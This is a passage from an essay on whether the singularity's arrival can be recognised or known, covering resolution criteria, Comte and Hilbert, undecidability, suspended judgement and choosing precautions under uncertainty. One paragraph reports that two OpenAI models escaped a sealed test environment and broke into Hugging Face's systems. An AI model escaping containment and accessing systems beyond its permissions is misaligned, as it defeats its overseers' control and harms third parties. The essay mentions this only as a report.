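In 2026 several prominent people announced that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk did so three days before Sam Altman made the July statement quoted near the beginning of this report, according to *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Musk was responding to an internet user's list of recent events, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. In August the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, announced that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Jack Clark agreed in October that it had begun. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects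 say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

These claims are about the present, but they are no easier to check than forecasts. The Collisons gave an exact date but named no event by which anyone could recognise it. Musk's list contains real events, but nobody had said in advance that they would mark the singularity. Almost any recent year has enough news for someone to assemble an impressive list.

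In 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the world had passed the event horizon and that takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity, and in December that we were on the eve of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). The first and last statements are compatible, since something falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity at the centre. But the December statement contradicts the July one, unless the meaning of "singularity" changed between them.

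Critics rejected the July statement within days. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, note that it came shortly after two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Their university's summary, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), objects that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. An expert cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) denied that the break-in proved the singularity had arrived. That article defines the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses humans, whereas ABC News defined it by self-improvement. The break-in is good evidence of hacking skill, which is not part of either definition.

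Altman has also made predictions that people can check. He wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, according to Fortune (2025). "Novel insights" is vague, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts under any sensible reading, so the prediction for 2026 came true. The prediction for 2027 can't fail, because Altman wrote only that the robots "may" arrive.

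### Writing a usable criterion

A resolution criterion has to settle the matter for people who otherwise disagree, so it needs an observation that both sides would accept, a deadline and somebody to decide. The table gives possible criteria for different meanings of "the singularity has begun".

| Meaning | Possible criterion | Satisfied by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Outside evaluators find that AI has made a leading company's progress at least 1.5 times as fast | Probably |
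| AI improves itself without people | A company's models keep improving for a year with no human researchers | No |
| Machines far surpass people | One system clearly beats the best specialists at 95 of 100 kinds of intellectual work listed in advance | No |
| Society changes at an unprecedented rate | World output doubles within four years | No |

With criteria like these, Altman and his critics could find out how much they really disagree.

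The economic criterion adapts an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, described in the RAND review. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3 per cent annual growth, while doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But the criterion might be met late, because a superintelligence could exist in a laboratory for some time before it affected the economy.

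The criterion about specialists is closer to the arrival question, but somebody has to choose the 100 kinds of work. Machines are often excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. The RAND review observes that a system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields might be close to beating them in the rest, or might have all the hardest work ahead of it. A critic could argue that the other 20 per cent contained everything important. The two sides therefore need to agree on the list before they know the results.

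Easily measured criteria tend to be narrower than the idea people care about, and therefore easier to meet. Sarma and his co-authors suspect this makes the dates on forecasting sites too early. They suggest that governments instead watch for several intermediate signs, such as AI completing software projects that take weeks or automating more than half of AI research. The second sign also needs a definition, because OpenAI's success rate on short research tasks doesn't measure the share of research its agents have automated.

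### Who would notice

Even a clear criterion is useless if nobody can observe whether the world satisfies it. Hutter argues that an intelligence explosion could be unobservable in this way. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants won't notice any change unless they can see the outside world, which will seem to slow down.

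Outsiders would see the simulated society speed up. For a while they could record it and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter suggests that its activity might eventually look like random noise to them, because maximally compressed information looks random. He asks whether intelligence has really exploded if the insiders feel no change and the outsiders see only noise.

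His example shows that a criterion should specify whose observations count and whose clock measures the time. The inhabitants could make a thousand years of progress while a single year passes outside. The problem is most serious for a society that keeps to itself. If its members cured diseases or designed better engines for outsiders, the outsiders could observe the results without following the thinking behind them.

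People already check work they can't follow in full. Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line every ten seconds without sleeping would take more than five years. According to Williams, independent mathematicians announced the day after publication that several proof-checking programs had verified every step.

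## When it is rational to accept that a question cannot be answered

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years before Alpöge proved it. Anyone who said during that time that nobody could ever know whether it was true would have been wrong. Likewise, concluding that we cannot know whether superintelligence will arrive takes a better reason than the fact that nobody has found out yet.

### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

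In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive*, gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never discover. He argued that people can learn about the stars only by looking, because sight is the only sense that reaches them. He thought looking could reveal their shapes, distances, sizes and movements, but not their chemistry.

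Starlight turned out to contain more information than Comte supposed. A prism spreads sunlight into a band of colours crossed by dark lines. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched some of these lines to the bright lines that sodium produces in a laboratory, and concluded that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 two astronomers in London had described the light of about 50 stars and reported nine elements in one of them, Aldebaran. According to Hearnshaw's *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (2010), five of the nine were right. Astronomers did not work out how much of each element a star contains until the middle of the twentieth century.

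The first clues were already in print when Comte wrote. Joseph Fraunhofer had studied the lines in sunlight and starlight in 1814 and 1823, but Hearnshaw thinks Comte had not read his papers.

Comte himself had described this kind of mistake. Someone who knows no mathematics, he wrote, can't understand how astronomers could measure the distance to a planet they can't visit. Someone who knows a little more accepts the distances but denies that anybody could weigh the Sun. Both take the limits of their own knowledge for the limits of everyone's, and Comte did the same with chemistry.

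Comte's general rule was better than his example. Under the rule, people will eventually answer a question about the stars if it clearly depends on visual observation, and they should give it up if it clearly requires something else. If neither is clear, they should suspend judgement until new knowledge settles which it is. Kirchhoff's method used only light, so the rule never excluded it. Comte's mistake was to treat the chemistry of the stars as a question that clearly required more than visual observation.

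### Du Bois-Reymond and Hilbert

In an 1872 address, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond claimed that nobody will ever explain consciousness in terms of its physical conditions. Unlike Comte, he granted scientists every physical discovery they could possibly make. Even if they knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain and could calculate all its past and future states, he argued, they would find only matter in motion, which he thought could not explain why anyone feels pain or smells a rose. Scientists say "ignoramus", Latin for "we do not know", about most unsolved problems, but he thought they must say "ignorabimus", "we will not know", about this one.

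Spectroscopy refuted Comte's argument, but no new instrument could refute Du Bois-Reymond's, because it already assumes perfect instruments. A new concept might refute it, since he relied heavily on finding the link between atoms and feelings inconceivable, and Comte had also been unable to conceive of a chemistry that used only light. Philosophers still disagree about consciousness, as the dispute over McGinn's similar argument shows.

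Even if du Bois-Reymond was right, his argument doesn't apply to whether superintelligence will arrive. He imagined somebody arranging atoms exactly as they were in Julius Caesar at the Rubicon. The copy would have Caesar's memories and ambitions, though its maker could never understand how the atoms produced them. So this limit on understanding, like cognitive closure, would not stop anyone from building a mind.

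The mathematician David Hilbert rejected "ignorabimus." In a lecture in Paris in 1900, he said he was convinced that mathematicians can settle every definite mathematical problem, either by solving it or by proving that no solution is possible. He admitted that nobody had proved this (Smith, *David Hilbert's Radio Address*). In Königsberg in September 1930, he extended his optimism to natural science and ended with a slogan that *Hilbert's 1930 Radio Address* (Smith, 2004) translates as "We must know, We will know."

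According to *Hilbert's Challenge*, Hilbert used Comte's failure to find an unsolvable problem to argue that none exist. But one mistaken example doesn't show that every question can be answered. We still can't find out, for instance, how many tyrannosaurs were alive at a particular moment.

The day before Hilbert's speech, at another conference in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem, which ruled out Hilbert's plan for a complete foundation for mathematics. University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* describes Comte as too pessimistic and Hilbert as too optimistic. This is fair to Hilbert's slogan of 1930 but a little hard on his view in 1900, when he counted a proof of impossibility as settling a problem.

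### What a proof of unanswerability looks like

The continuum hypothesis, which Hilbert placed first on his list of problems in 1900, is about the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, can't be paired off with the whole numbers, so there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no set of real numbers has a size between those two.

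Cantor and Hilbert failed to settle the continuum hypothesis. In 1938 Gödel proved that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute it, by describing a restricted universe of sets in which the axioms and the hypothesis are both true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed how to enlarge a universe of sets so that the axioms remain true and the hypothesis becomes false, so the axioms can't prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

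This is about the best reason anyone could have for saying that a question cannot be answered. The proofs show that one specific method of inquiry, deduction from the standard axioms, will never produce an answer. They apply to future mathematicians and machines as much as to Cantor.

But mathematicians still disagree about what follows. Cohen thought the proofs showed that the question has no answer. Gödel thought they showed only that the axioms were too weak, and he proposed adding new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, Gödel's proposed axioms settled many other questions that the existing axioms couldn't, but the standard versions can't settle the continuum hypothesis. So even a proof that a question can't be answered applies only to the methods it specifies.

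A physical barrier, such as the loss of nearly every trace of the tyrannosaurs, can be as good a reason as a proof for accepting that a question cannot be answered. To show that people cannot settle whether a singularity will come, someone would likewise have to identify the ways they might find out and explain why each is blocked. The theorems about undecidable classes do not provide this explanation, and the simplest way to find out, waiting, is open to anyone who lives long enough.

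### What repeated failure shows

Repeated failure to solve a problem can be evidence that it has no solution. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that people "knew" this was impossible long before anyone proved it.

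Gasarch was less lucky with a problem called 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple but clever method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length, and he believed that no method was substantially faster. One of his reasons was that many people had tried and failed to find one, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. He gave this reason in notes he wrote about two years before publishing them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). A faster method appeared in October 2026.

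Repeated failure to solve a problem makes it more likely that no solution exists, but does not rule one out. Suppose you initially think a problem has a 50 per cent chance of having a solution, and that each decade of work has a 20 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. After five decades without success, the chance that there is no solution rises to about 75 per cent. If somebody then invents a tool with an 80 per cent chance of finding a solution where there is one, the tool still has about a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem.

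AI has recently been such a tool in theoretical computer science. For example, it overturned a belief about a problem called 3-SAT. One version of the problem starts with a set of conditions on a party's guest list, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". The problem is to tell whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions. With 30 possible guests there are more than a billion lists, and each extra person doubles the number.

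In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed number *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps for *n* people. If *c* were 0.1, for example, the minimum number of steps would double with every ten extra people. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, but researchers used it to show that many other problems must be hard if it is true.

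In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The number of steps still grows very fast, but the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so no fixed *c* works. The refutation came with a proof in Lean. Anthropic released its own soon afterwards, and within days two researchers had posted simpler versions. A barrier that rests on an unproved assumption can therefore disappear quickly, along with the conclusions that depended on it.

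The old belief is still useful in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility for any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger problem. So the refutation settles a question of principle but doesn't help anyone solve practical problems faster.

AI can also prove that something is impossible when the only earlier evidence was that people had failed to do it. In October OpenAI found a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in roughly *n* to the power 2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that somebody would improve on this or that, after long enough without an improvement, he would begin to suspect that nobody could. He never considered that anybody would prove it. By the end of November OpenAI had proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for arithmetic circuits,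 a standard mathematical model of such calculations.

Some open questions may not be answered soon. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, these were less than a tenth of the problems it had given its AI. Someone who had predicted failure for each problem separately would have been right more than nine times out of ten, but would have been wrong to predict that all of them would remain unsolved for ever.

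### "Unanswerable" as a forecast

Anyone who says a question will never be answered is predicting what all future inquirers will be able to do. Without a proof or a known barrier, this prediction is very ambitious, and Popper's argument counts against it because the prediction depends on methods nobody has invented yet.

A deadline makes such a forecast much safer. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in hardness assumptions such as a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them "in the near future". Both the stronger version and the original were disproved ten years later, so his forecast was reasonable, but it would have been wrong to predict that nobody would ever disprove them.

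Even experts who become wary of forecasting find it hard to stop. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. Less than five years later, it was finding proofs itself. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. Yet he still believes it won't come up with the new techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

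The claim that nobody will ever know whether superintelligence will exist some day can be true only if superintelligence never arrives or arrives unnoticed. The claim is therefore close to a confident prediction that superintelligence will never arrive, although it sounds modest. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of arriving some day, and that people would notice it, can give at most a 70 per cent chance that the question will never be answered.

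People who call the question unanswerable may mean only that nobody can know the answer in advance. That is probably true of a precise date, but it doesn't rule out learning more as the date approaches.

### Suspending judgement

Someone who can neither answer a question nor show that it is unanswerable can suspend judgement. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argued that suspending judgement is an attitude of its own and more than a lack of belief. A person who has never heard of superintelligence has no belief about whether it will arrive, but hasn't suspended judgement either, because that requires considering the question and leaving it open.

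Friedman also argued that suspending judgement differs from having a credence near 50 per cent. Suppose you have no evidence about ten unrelated statements and give each an even chance. The chance that all ten are true is then less than one in a thousand. Yet it seems reasonable to suspend judgement about whether they are all true, since you know nothing about any of them. If she is right, a person can put the chance of superintelligence by 2045 at 20 per cent and still suspend judgement about whether it will arrive. Leaving the question open would then not require imprecise credences or Cowen's radical agnosticism.

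In later work Friedman tied suspension closely to inquiry, so that people who suspend judgement are still, in some sense, asking the question. This seems too strict in general, since a palaeontologist can suspend judgement about whether the number of tyrannosaurs that ever lived was odd while being sure that nobody will ever find out. But Friedman's view suits the question of whether a singularity will come, because new evidence about it appears every month.

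Comte thought people should suspend judgement until they had decisive evidence. That is sensible for a firm yes or no, but a credence should change with every relevant piece of evidence. A person could decide in advance to stop suspending judgement once their credence rises above 95 per cent or falls below 5 per cent, and watch the intermediate signs that the RAND review recommends. Someone who can't imagine any evidence that would end their suspension is probably claiming that the question is unanswerable rather than suspending judgement, and that claim requires an argument.

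### Acting without an answer

A driver can suspend judgement about whether she will crash and still fasten her seat belt. In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They thought preparation requires a foundation of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions that can adapt quickly.

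Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replied that all of these depend on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply. Paying attention to the present helps only if it reveals something about what will happen next. Knowing which institutions will adapt well also requires prediction.

Bostrom is right that preparation needs some prediction, but the prediction can be very rough. City planners have to expect fires, but they can put fire stations in sensible places without predicting which house will burn down. Bostrom accepts that flexible plans are often a good idea. His strongest point is that people can avoid some traps only by seeing them in advance. Planners can learn from each fire because most of the city survives it, but if losing control of a superintelligence were irreversible, nobody could learn from the first failure.

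How much people need to predict depends on the decision. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 100 units. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss without it is above 0.01, because the expected loss is then more than 1 unit. If the evidence supports any credence from 0.002 to 0.5, the expected loss could be anywhere from 0.2 to 50 units, so people need a further rule to decide whether to buy the precaution.

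They might also be able to pay for a study first. Suppose the study would cost 0.1 units and reveal which end of the range is correct, and that people would then buy the precaution only if the chance was 0.5.

| Choice | Expected cost if the chance is 0.002 | Expected cost if the chance is 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 50 | 25.1 |
| Buy the precaution now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay for the study, then decide | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

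A worst-case rule compares the highest expected cost of each choice, which is 50 for doing nothing, 1 for buying the precaution immediately and 1.1 for studying first. Buying the precaution immediately is therefore the best choice under this rule. A midpoint rule uses the middle of the range, 0.251, which here amounts to treating the two ends as equally likely and comparing the averages. Under this rule, the precaution is still better than doing nothing, but studying first is better than both, because there is an even chance that the study will save most of the cost of the precaution.

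However, waiting for the study can be dangerous. The study saves 0.3 units on average, and a 0.3 per cent chance of suffering the loss while waiting would cancel that out. If the 25.1 per cent chance of the loss were spread evenly over 25 years, the study would have to finish in less than four months to be worth waiting for.

The rules disagree more sharply when the precaution itself involves a large loss. Suppose it meant losing 40 units and no study were possible. Under the worst-case rule, we would still take the precaution, because 40 is less than the worst-case expected loss of 50. Under the midpoint rule, we would reject it, because the expected loss without it is only 25.1. Neither rule is obviously right. The worst-case rule leaves out evidence that the chance may be low, and the midpoint depends on how we measure the range. If we measure it by ratios, the midpoint between 0.002 and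 0.5 is about 0.03, which makes the expected loss only about 3 units.

People may not need to choose between the rules when a precaution is cheap. If their estimates of the chance of a loss range from 0.02 to 0.9, they could still agree to spend 1 unit on preventing it, because every estimate is above 0.01. A range from 0.002 to 0.5 is much narrower, but it includes estimates below 0.01.
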